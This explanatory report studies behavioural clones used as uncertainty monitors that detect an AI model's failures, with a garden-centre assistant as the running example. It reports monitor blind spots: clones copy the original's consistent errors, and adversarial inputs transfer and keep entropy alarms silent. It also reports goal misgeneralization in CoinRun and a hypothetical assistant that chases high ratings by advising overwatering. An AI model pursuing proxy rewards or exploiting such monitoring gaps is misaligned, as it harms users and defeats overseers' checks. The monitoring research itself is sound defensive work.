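Any divergence that remains after training adds to the clone's average entropy on its training data, according to Zucchet and Linderman's equation. If the assistant adjusts its advice to the size of the pot, the compost and the season, but the clone can keep track only of the plant's name, the clone will be uncertain about many questions that the assistant answers correctly. If a larger clone is much more certain about the same questions, the first one was probably too small. A larger clone will be just as uncertain if the missing information is not in the log.

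### Several right answers

Sometimes the original's choices vary because several of them are right, as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Making two action heads agree*, measured the effect on a robot policy that uses flow matching, the method described earlier of turning random numbers into a movement step by step. Their policy generates each movement twice, with one branch producing joint angles and another producing positions of the robot's hand. A monitor calculates the distance between the two versions, and a large distance should mean that something is wrong. But the branches draw their random numbers separately, so one may go left around an obstacle while the other goes right. The average distance is

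E[D] = P(same side) × E[D | same side] + P(different sides) × E[D | different sides]

In one simulated task, the distance averaged 18 to 24 millimetres when both branches chose the same side and 151 to 160 millimetres when they chose different sides. If the typical distances are 20 and 155 millimetres and the branches choose different sides half the time, the average is 87.5 millimetres. The cases where they choose different sides, which is a harmless difference in route, contribute 77.5 millimetres of that average, or 89%. Across two such tasks, the measured share was between 81% and 90%. It was 92% to 95% when the researchers compared the hand positions generated by separately trained policies, which is closer to comparing several clones.

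These tasks were designed to have two routes. On LIBERO-Plus, a broader set of simulated robot tasks, the researchers identified the steps in successful runs where the demonstrations showed more than one way to continue. The monitor raised false alarms on 9.75% of those steps and 8.19% of the others. Scores based only on the robot's observations showed no such increase. The effect was probably small because the monitored branches had hardly learned the alternatives. Only about 2% of the movements they generated followed the less common one. A clone that had learned the alternatives properly might cause more false alarms.

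Comparing clones' full probability distributions avoids part of this problem, because two clones that predict the same even split do not disagree. If the clones can only generate samples, the operator can start them from the same random numbers. Among Sun and colleagues' separately trained policies, sharing random numbers reduced the total disagreement to between 17% and 57% of its earlier level, while keeping 62% to 93% of the disagreement between movements on the same side. Neither method helps an alarm based on a single clone's output entropy, which goes off at every fork unless someone specifies which actions are equally good.

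### Copied errors

Failures go undetected mainly because the clone copies the assistant's errors. For example, the assistant always gets the new petunia mentioned earlier wrong, and the clone becomes less uncertain as it sees more records of that wrong answer. Suppose the clone starts with the equivalent of one imaginary record for each of the three answers. After n real records, all with the same answer, it gives that answer a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 3).

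| Records of the petunia | Probability of the logged answer | Clone's entropy | Alarm at 1.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.58 bits | Yes |
| 3 | 67% | 1.25 bits | Yes |
| 4 | 71% | 1.15 bits | No |
| 50 | 96% | 0.27 bits | No |

The alarm goes off only for the first four customers. The numbers would be the same if the assistant's answer were right. If nobody corrects the assistant after those four alarms, the clone learns the mistake as normal behaviour.

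*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) mathematically analyses the teacher's error against the truth, the student's error against the teacher, and the student's error against the truth. When the teacher misses part of the task's structure, training brings the student closer to the teacher, but the student's error against the truth stops falling.

Experiments show that students pick up their own teacher's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues counted the background jets that each teacher wrongly accepted as the kind being sought. In all 30 combinations of teacher and student, the student repeated more of these mistakes when trained to imitate the teacher than when the same network was trained without one. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. Shared difficulty can't explain this difference, because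 the students were judging the same jet.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, measured how much more often a student agreed with its teacher than control models did, separating the teacher's right answers from its wrong ones. The controls had the same starting weights as the student but did not learn from the teacher. On a dataset of small photographs, with a teacher trained on distorted images and a student that relied mostly on that teacher, the student's agreement on the teacher's wrong answers was about 12 percentage points higher than the controls'. The overall agreement figures imply that it was only two or three points higher on the right answers. Part of this difference is expected, because the controls learned many of the right answers from the correct labels but could not learn the teacher's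 particular mistakes that way. With a teacher trained on undistorted images, agreement on wrong answers was only about 0.2 points higher, so the amount of copying depends heavily on the teacher.

Both studies also gave the students correct labels. The garden centre's clone has none, so nothing in its training data contradicts the assistant.

### Consistent and occasional mistakes

A clone copies a mistake with confidence only if the original makes it consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in language models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer errors that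 varied, but about as many self-consistent ones. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that a clone copies with confidence.

On the other hand, many answers that look confident change when the question is repeated. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model gave confident wrong answers to 57.3% of a set of factual questions. Asking each question five times and withholding the answer if the results disagreed cut this to 4.9%, but the model then answered only 28.2% of the questions. A clone could learn this variation from the log if customers often repeat questions. It would then be uncertain about many of the original's mistakes, but also about many of the original's right answers.

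Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *ErrOPD* whether students also learn a teacher's occasional mistakes. They trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, which the students almost never did on their own. When students were trained on text written by the teacher, which is how the garden centre trains its clone, their rate of this error rose by 19 to 23 percentage points. A student that has learned the 20% rate exactly has an entropy of 0.72 bits at the point where the list might end early. It is therefore somewhat uncertain there, but would have almost no uncertainty if it had learned an error the teacher made every time.

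A fidelity test that checks only the students' most likely output can miss this copying. In one family of models, that output was still a complete list after the students had learned the error, and lists ended early only in sampled outputs. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking samples as well.

They also found a training method that delayed the copying. The student writes its own answers, and each token is scored by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student. This method minimises the reverse KL divergence, so the update for a token depends on how often the student already produces it, and a mistake that the student almost never makes receives very little training. After 42 steps, the error rate had risen by less than 0.05 percentage points on average, but in one setting three of eight students had learned the error after 210 steps. A clone trained this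 way might keep assigning low probability to the original's occasional mistakes for a while. But the method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the garden centre cannot get.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can fail even when none of its individual actions looks doubtful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

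Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent's uncertainty could reveal the failure. When an uncertainty score passed a threshold, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the next action. Five of the scores were computed from the first agent's action probabilities, such as their entropy or the probability of the most likely action. Over 1,000 levels, using any of these five scores worked better than never asking for help. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin. Asking at random worked better than using any of the five scores, probably because some of the requests came early enough to help.

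The researchers then trained two more monitors on the test levels to find out what information was available. The monitor given the game image triggered a help request on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The monitor given only the agent's internal features did so on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin.

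Trinh and colleagues did not train a clone, so applying their result to clones is an inference, though a fairly strong one for output entropy. A perfect clone would have the same action probabilities as the agent, and therefore the same entropy, which is one of the five scores that failed. The clone builds its own internal features, but its training does little to make it represent a coin that hardly affects the agent's actions. An ensemble of clones might still disagree when the coin first appears in an unusual place, but that disagreement should disappear once the log contains many runs in which the agent passes the coin.

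The garden centre's assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose its makers trained it to give answers that customers rated highly, and customers preferred frequent watering because it felt attentive. The assistant might recommend frequent watering fluently and consistently, even for a cactus, and a clone would learn the same preference.

### Inputs designed to fool the original

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can create them without access to the target model's internals. The attacker sends inputs to the target, trains a substitute on its answers, and alters an input until the substitute gets it wrong. The altered input often fools the target too, even if the two models have different architectures.

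The attacker's substitute is a clone built in much the same way as the garden centre's, so an input that fools both the substitute and the original may well fool the garden centre's clone too. The attacker can also aim for inputs that the substitute gets wrong with high confidence. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), a study of attacks on detectors of fake audio, cites evidence that adversarial examples are more likely to transfer when the substitute's wrong answer is more confident. An entropy alarm is therefore unlikely to go off on the inputs that transfer best.

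This problem gets worse as the clone imitates the original more closely. According to the overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), more adversarial examples transfer as the substitute model learns the target's decision boundary more accurately.

Adversarial examples don't always transfer, however. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that examples designed to cause any wrong answer transferred more readily than examples designed to cause a particular one. If the original and the clone give different wrong answers, a disagreement check would catch an attack that the entropy alarm misses. These results show that confident joint failures exist and that an attacker can find them, but not how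 often ordinary customers would run into them.

### Can a clone know better than the original?

A clone that starts as a pretrained language model has already learned something about plants. If its pretraining text included advice to water orchids weekly, it might not fully learn the original's answer of "daily", and its uncertainty would then reveal the original's mistake. This is the best reason to hope that an alarm based on the clone's uncertainty can catch some consistent errors.

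*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) supports part of this idea. It trained strong language models on answers from weaker ones, without correct labels. The strong students often became more accurate than their weak supervisors. They still agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. They also gave the supervisor's wrong answers lower probabilities, which is closer to what an alarm would need.

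This resistance weakened with training. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. The study warns that future models may imitate their supervisors more easily, because their pretraining data will include more of the supervisors' behaviour.

Suppose that, for orchids, the clone's prior knowledge has the same weight as 20 records of "weekly", and the log contains only "daily".

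| Records of "daily" | Probability of "daily" | Clone's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits |
| 20 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 200 | 91% | 0.44 bits |

Before cloning, the model gives a different answer from the original with high confidence. A disagreement check would detect this, but an entropy alarm would not. As the model learns the original's mistake, its entropy rises to a peak of 1 bit and then falls. Even that peak is below the garden centre's threshold, because the probability is split between only two answers. Prior knowledge would therefore help an entropy alarm only during part of training, and only with a lower threshold.

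Whether a clone copies a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear models and finds that a student can filter out random noise in its teacher's answers, but that gaps in what the teacher can represent limit how good the student becomes. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises other theoretical work that similarly finds that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct the errors. Random mistakes are easier to find because repeated sampling exposes them. An operator most needs a second model to find systematic mistakes, but these are the ones a clone is most likely to copy.

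Imitation removed many more of the jet-tagging students' mistakes than it added, but these students also trained on correct labels, and their teachers were mostly more accurate than they were. The teacher got about half of the top-quark jets that were hardest for it wrong. On those jets, students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and imitation pulled the students that had one towards its mistakes.

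A monitoring clone is also usually much smaller than the original, which reverses the weak-to-strong arrangement. It will therefore seldom know more than the original, though it may know different things. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Most of these errors were therefore particular to one model, and a second model could have exposed them if it had not been trained to imitate that model.

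This is an argument for light cloning, and the results of Cui and colleagues are loosely consistent with it. Their clone's AUROC levelled off after about 50 prompts, with a slight decrease that they attribute to minor overfitting. They did not measure whether the later training made the clone copy more mistakes.

The garden centre could also keep a copy of the small model from before cloning and compare it with the clone. If cloning raised the probability of "daily" for orchids from 5% to 97%, training on the log reversed the small model's earlier prediction. The change is log₂(0.97/0.05), or 4.3 bits. It would be largest for the original's consistent mistakes, which the clone's entropy doesn't reveal. It would also be large wherever the original is right and the small model was wrong, so someone would still have to check which one is right.

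## Testing a clone as a monitor and setting its threshold

Little of the evidence so far separates the benefit of imitating the original from the benefit of using any second model. Cui and colleagues compared a model before and after cloning, and cloning raised the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.03 on one set of questions. A larger experiment could settle how much imitation matters and when.

### A comparison that isolates cloning

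The experiment would give the same inputs to the clone and to four rivals, and measure how well each score predicts the original's failures.

| Rival score | What the comparison with the clone would show |
|---|---|
| The identical model before cloning | How much imitation adds to shared difficulty |
| The original's own uncertainty, where available | Whether a second model is needed at all |
| A simple novelty score, such as how rare the plant is in the log | Whether the clone does more than detect unfamiliar inputs |
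| A predictor trained on labelled failures | How much the operator loses by not grading answers |

The clone and its uncloned twin must use the same uncertainty formula, since the choice of formula mattered more than cloning in the study by Cui and colleagues. A clone of a rival's assistant, the control suggested earlier for fidelity, would also help here. If the rival's clone predicts the original's failures as well as the original's own clone does, the benefit doesn't come from imitating the original.

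The experiment needs many graded answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the gain Cui and colleagues found. With 1,000 wrong answers out of 20,000, the standard error is about 0.01. Comparing two scores on the same answers is somewhat more precise than these standard errors imply, because an unusually hard sample affects both scores.

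Researchers should also vary how much the gaps in the clone's log overlap with the gaps in the original's training data, so they need to train the original themselves. Suppose the test covers 100 plants equally, the original fails on exactly the 20 missing from its training data, and the clone is uncertain about exactly the 20 missing from its log.

| Plants missing from both | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 |
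| 10 | 0.69 |
| 4 (expected by chance) | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.38 |

As the overlap shrinks, the alarm's AUROC should fall in roughly this way if the alarm depends on shared coverage gaps, but change little if it depends on shared difficulty.

Finally, researchers should report results separately for unfamiliar inputs and for consistent errors on familiar ones. They can find the consistent errors by asking the original each question many times, as Tan and colleagues did. In the earlier list of ten plants, the clone's AUROC was 0.76 overall. Measured against the seven right answers, it was 0.93 for the pitcher plant and the Venus flytrap but 0.43 for the orchid. A reader who saw only the overall figure would not know that the alarm is no use for the orchid.

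### Predictors trained on labelled failures

The last alternative in the table has been studied separately. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) proposed that every deployed AI system should come with an assessor. This model is trained on the system's test results and estimates the probability of each possible result for a given system on a given problem.

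Assessors that see only the question have had mixed results. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 simple assessors for each of 41 language models, using a difficult multiple-choice exam. Most were close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The assessors did worse on a different set of questions.

Predictors that also see the answer do much better. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a language model's answers were right, using about 10,000 graded exam answers from that language model. They then trained a general version on graded answers from eight language models.

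| Model being predicted | Trained on that model's answers | Trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.876 |

The figures are AUROCs. The Phi-3-mini result matters most for an operator, because Phi-3-mini was not among the eight models. The garden centre could therefore use a predictor trained on other assistants' graded answers without grading any of its own assistant's. A clone's main advantage is that it needs no labels, and this predictor would need none from the original either, but it did need labels from similar questions. When Xiao and colleagues moved the general predictor from exam questions to trivia, it still ranked answers well, but its confidence was off by about 10 percentage points on average. Adjusting its output with 5% of the new data cut this error to 3 points.

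*SAFE* (2025) comes closest to the proposed comparison, although it did not include a clone. It trained failure detectors on successful and failed runs of robot policies that follow written instructions, then tested the detectors on both the training tasks and new ones. The table shows average AUROCs in simulation.

| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own probabilities (highest uncertainty in each action) | 0.56 | 0.62 |
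| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Predictor trained on labelled runs | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The policy's own probabilities were available for only two of the four combinations of policy and test, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. The version of random network distillation was also trained on failed runs, unlike a pure novelty score, but it still lost much more of its accuracy on new tasks than the labelled predictor did. The labelled predictor had an advantage because it used the policy's internal features, which the garden centre cannot access in a rented assistant.

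The earlier robot tests showed that unfamiliar scenes and failures don't always coincide. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023, *Asking for Help*) therefore used labelled runs to train a door-opening robot to estimate how likely it was to succeed from its current situation.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A score can have a high AUROC without separating right answers from wrong ones within a task. Suppose the garden centre tests its alarm on 1,000 questions about common plants and 1,000 about rare ones. The clone's entropy is 0.2 bits on every common-plant question and 1.4 bits on every rare-plant question.

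| | Wrong answers | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common plants | 50 | 950 | 0.50 |
| Rare plants | 400 | 600 | 0.50 |
| All together | 450 | 1,550 | 0.75 |

The clone cannot rank answers within either group, but most wrong answers concern rare plants and most right ones concern common plants. In 54% of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer is about a rare plant and the right one is about a common plant. The clone orders all these pairs correctly. Another 41% of pairs come from the same group and count as half right, which brings the AUROC to 0.75.

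That still helps decide which kinds of question staff should answer, but the garden centre could decide this from the two failure rates alone. Keller and colleagues found this pattern in robots, where uncertainty separated tasks much better than it separated runs of the same task.

Tests on new kinds of question can expose the problem. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, trained assessors for 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. One kind of assessor used word embeddings (lists of numbers representing the words in a question). Another was a fine-tuned Llama model. The third used 0-to-5 ratings of each question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The table gives the average AUROC on test questions from the same tasks as the training questions, from new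 tasks, and from new benchmarks.

| Assessor | Same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The embeddings had probably helped the first assessor recognise which benchmark a question came from, and so estimate how often the model failed on it. This knowledge didn't help on new benchmarks, where the embedding assessor's AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.85 to 0.40, worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to features that stop being informative when the benchmark changes.

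An evaluation of a clone should therefore report the AUROC within each topic as well as overall. It should also include a baseline that assigns every question the average failure rate of its topic. If the clone does no better than this baseline, it has learned only which topics are hard. Combining topics can also make a clone look worse than it is. If its entropy is higher on one topic for reasons unrelated to failure, it may rank answers well within every topic but poorly overall.

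### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Once a score has passed these tests, the operator has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. The 1.2-bit threshold in the garden centre example was arbitrary. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that limits false alarms, and it works with any score. Its simplest form has four steps.

1. The operator collects n inputs that the original handled correctly and that the clone did not train on.
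2. The operator computes the clone's uncertainty on each. For a run with many steps, this can be the highest uncertainty at any step.
3. The operator chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α, sorts the n scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. An alarm goes off when a new score is above the threshold.

With 99 right answers and α at 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new right answer comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

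Small samples allow only loose limits. The list of ten plants contains seven right answers. At α = 25%, the threshold is the sixth score, 1.00 bit, and both the pitcher plant and the flytrap raise alarms. At α = 20%, it is the seventh score, 1.45 bits, and the alarm misses the flytrap. At α = 10%, the threshold would be the eighth score, but there are only seven, too few to guarantee so low a rate.

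The head gardener has to grade these answers, but an ungraded sample would work almost as well if failures are rare. Applying the same steps to all answers, right or wrong, limits the share that raise an alarm. If at most 10% of all answers raise an alarm and 95% of answers are right, then at most 10.5% of the right answers (10% ÷ 0.95) can raise one.

Uncertainty may naturally change during a robot's run, so *SAFE* sets a separate threshold for each moment, equal to the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. It chooses the margins so that a new successful run has a probability of at least 1 − α of staying below the threshold throughout.

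### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that the new score and the n earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Suppose the garden centre sets its threshold in summer, when customers mostly ask about tomatoes and basil. In winter they ask about houseplants such as orchids and air plants, which are rarer in the log, so the clone is more uncertain even about questions that the original answers correctly. A new winter score is then no longer equally likely to have any rank among the summer scores, and the false-alarm rate could be 30% with a threshold set for 10%.

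In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address this problem for robots. They added distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions, ran the policy again under these conditions, and included the new runs when setting thresholds. They measured the result by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (P) and the share of failures caught (R) as 2PR/(P + R). For one policy on a real robot, including the new runs when setting thresholds raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, while using them only to train the failure predictor raised it to 0.58. An operator can use this method to prepare for changes that are easy to imagine, but the deployment conditions may still differ from all of them.

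Even when scores are exchangeable, the limit on false alarms holds only on average over the samples an operator might have drawn, as Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. With a target of 10%, the true false-alarm rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points when the sample has 99 right answers, and about 1 point when it has 999.

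The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses. If the scores were random, an alarm set for a 10% false-alarm rate would meet that rate but miss 90% of wrong answers.

An operator with labelled failures can reverse the method and set the threshold from the failures' scores. The lowest score among the three failures in the plant list is the orchid's 0.22 bits. If the alarm goes off at or above that value, it misses a new failure with a probability of at most 25%. But it also goes off for four of the seven right answers, so limiting missed failures can cause many false alarms when the original makes confident mistakes.

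Farid and colleagues limit both kinds of error by training a predictor on labelled runs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

where N is the number of environments in which the robot was tested, and KL is the divergence between the distribution of predictors after training and one chosen beforehand. If KL is 5 and δ is 1%, the added term is 8.3 percentage points for 1,000 environments and 2.7 for 10,000. The error rate here combines false alarms and missed failures. If only 5% of runs fail, a limit of 8.3% is useless, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 5% of the time. The researchers therefore also derive limits that weigh the two kinds of error separately. Their guarantees too require new environments to come from the same distribution as the training ones.

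### When failures are rare

Even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions and gets 5% of them wrong, an alarm that flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones will flag 300 wrong answers and 1,900 right ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Right answers | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
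| Total | 2,200 | 7,800 | 10,000 |

The precision, or share of alarms that are correct, is 300 ÷ 2,200, or about 14%. In general, if f is the failure rate, R the share of failures caught and A the false-alarm rate,

precision = fR / [fR + (1 − f)A]

The alarm may still be worthwhile. Staff who checked the 2,200 flagged answers would find 300 mistakes, compared with about 110 if they checked 2,200 answers at random. At two minutes per answer, checking the flagged answers would take about 73 hours, or 15 minutes for each mistake found. Among the answers that raised no alarm, 2.6% would be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. A stricter threshold that caught 40% of mistakes with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 200 true alarms and 475 false ones, a precision of 30%.

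A monitor's precision depends on how often the policy fails, so a figure from one setting can mislead in another. Gokmen and colleagues report that their door-opening monitor caught 81% of failures with a precision of 86%, and that it raised false alarms on as little as 14% of successful runs. The robot succeeded 85% of the time. At that success rate, catching 81% of failures and raising false alarms on 14% of successes would give a precision of only about 51%. For a precision of 86%, about half the runs would have to fail.

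F1 has the same weakness. In the real-robot test by Rajaprakash and colleagues, roughly 58% of the runs failed, so predicting failure for every run gave an F1 of 0.73, higher than any trained monitor's.

A threshold based on costs is therefore better. If a check costs £1 and an uncaught mistake costs £15, an answer is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 15, or 6.7%. The garden centre could estimate that chance by grading a sample of answers at each level of entropy.

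If the operator instead has a maximum acceptable error rate, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring the largest share of inputs the system can answer unaided while staying below that rate. In the table above, the assistant could answer 78% of questions unaided with an error rate of 2.6%. In their experiments, lowering the acceptable error rate from 20% to 10% sharply reduced this share and changed which pairings of language model and assessor performed best. The monitor with the best overall AUROC may therefore not be the best at the operator's threshold.

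### Choosing a threshold without test data

All these methods need examples from the conditions the original will face. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) studied what to do without such examples. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), contains navigation puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. An agent called the novice has mastered its training tasks but faces unfamiliar ones. At every step, a rule decides whether the novice or a more capable expert acts, and each step by the expert carries a penalty.

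The rule might hand over control whenever the novice's entropy exceeds a threshold. The best threshold depends on how the novice behaves when it struggles, but it doesn't struggle on its training tasks. The researchers therefore did trial runs of the handover with substitutes.

| Role | Real test | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that may need help | Novice | Deliberately weakened novice |
| Agent that helps | Expert | Novice |
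| Tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Training tasks |

To make the weakened novice, they halved the training for puzzles and games and used 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot tasks. In the rehearsal, they tried 11 thresholds spread across the weakened novice's range of confidence and kept the one that earned the most after fees. They then applied that threshold to the novice in the real test.

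Methods tuned this way achieved the best result in 14 of 19 environments. That count overstates the evidence for tuning, because about a dozen tuned methods were compared with only three fixed rules: always ask the expert, never ask, or toss a coin. A better test was to choose the threshold using the real novice, expert and test tasks. This barely improved performance in most environments (two video games were exceptions), so the thresholds chosen in rehearsal were usually nearly as good as the best available.

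The selection of the 19 environments also favours the method. Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not make a weakened novice that performed roughly as badly on the training tasks as the real novice did on the test tasks, and they note that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of these. Matching the two novices also requires knowing how well the real one does on the test tasks, which an operator may have to estimate.

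A good threshold could not make up for a poor score. Asking for help at random, at a tuned frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method was best in more than three. Replacing the simple rules with a neural network trained on the test tasks substantially improved results in 10 of the 19 environments.

### Could a weakened original validate a clone?

The rehearsal in YRC-Bench suggests a way to test a clone without human grading, although YRC-Bench did not use clones itself. The garden centre cannot weaken an assistant it rents, but the technology company may offer a smaller or older version. If it does, the garden centre could do the following.

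1. Put the logged questions to the weaker assistant and record its answers.
2. Train a clone on some of those answers.
3. Put the remaining questions to both assistants, and count the weaker one's answer as wrong when it differs from the stronger one's.
4. Measure how well the clone's uncertainty predicts these differences, and choose a threshold.

This would be an easy way to check whether the alarm works at all. If a clone of the weaker assistant can't predict that assistant's mistakes, a clone of the stronger one probably can't either.

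A good result would be less informative. If both assistants wrongly recommend daily watering for orchids, the test counts the answer as right and a silent alarm as correct. The weaker assistant's mistakes are also probably easier to detect, because the results of Tan and colleagues suggest that fewer of them would be consistent. The test would therefore probably overstate how many failures the real alarm catches, so the garden centre should still grade some of the stronger assistant's answers.

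### When the original is updated

A clone and its threshold apply to only one version of the original. The garden centre can detect an unannounced update by asking the original a fixed set of questions every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Asking each question several times helps distinguish an update from the normal variation in answers.

After an update, the garden centre can put the logged questions to the new version, without waiting for new customers, and train the clone on the new answers alone. If it kept the old answers, the clone would learn the new version's behaviour more slowly. Suppose the log contains 200 records of the old answer for orchids, "daily", and the new version has said "weekly" 50 times. The simple counting clone from the petunia example would give "weekly" a probability of only 20% if it used all 250 records, compared with 96% if it used only the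 new ones. For the same reason, starting again from the model as it was before cloning is safer than continuing to train the old clone.

The threshold also needs resetting, because scores from the old and new clones are not exchangeable. The estimate of how many failures the alarm catches needs redoing as well, since the update may have corrected some mistakes and introduced others. If the new version correctly says "weekly" for orchids, a check that compares its answers with the old clone's predictions would flag the correction as a possible error.

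Predictors trained on labelled failures also become outdated, although less completely. Gokmen and colleagues retrain their predictor for every new version of the robot's policy, using labelled runs from earlier versions, so at first it reflects how the robot used to fail. The general predictor built by Xiao and colleagues worked on language models it had never trained on, so it might still work after an update. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, pool information from many models in one assessor, so that a new model has to answer only a few test questions. At the garden centre, the head gardener could grade about a hundred answers after each update.
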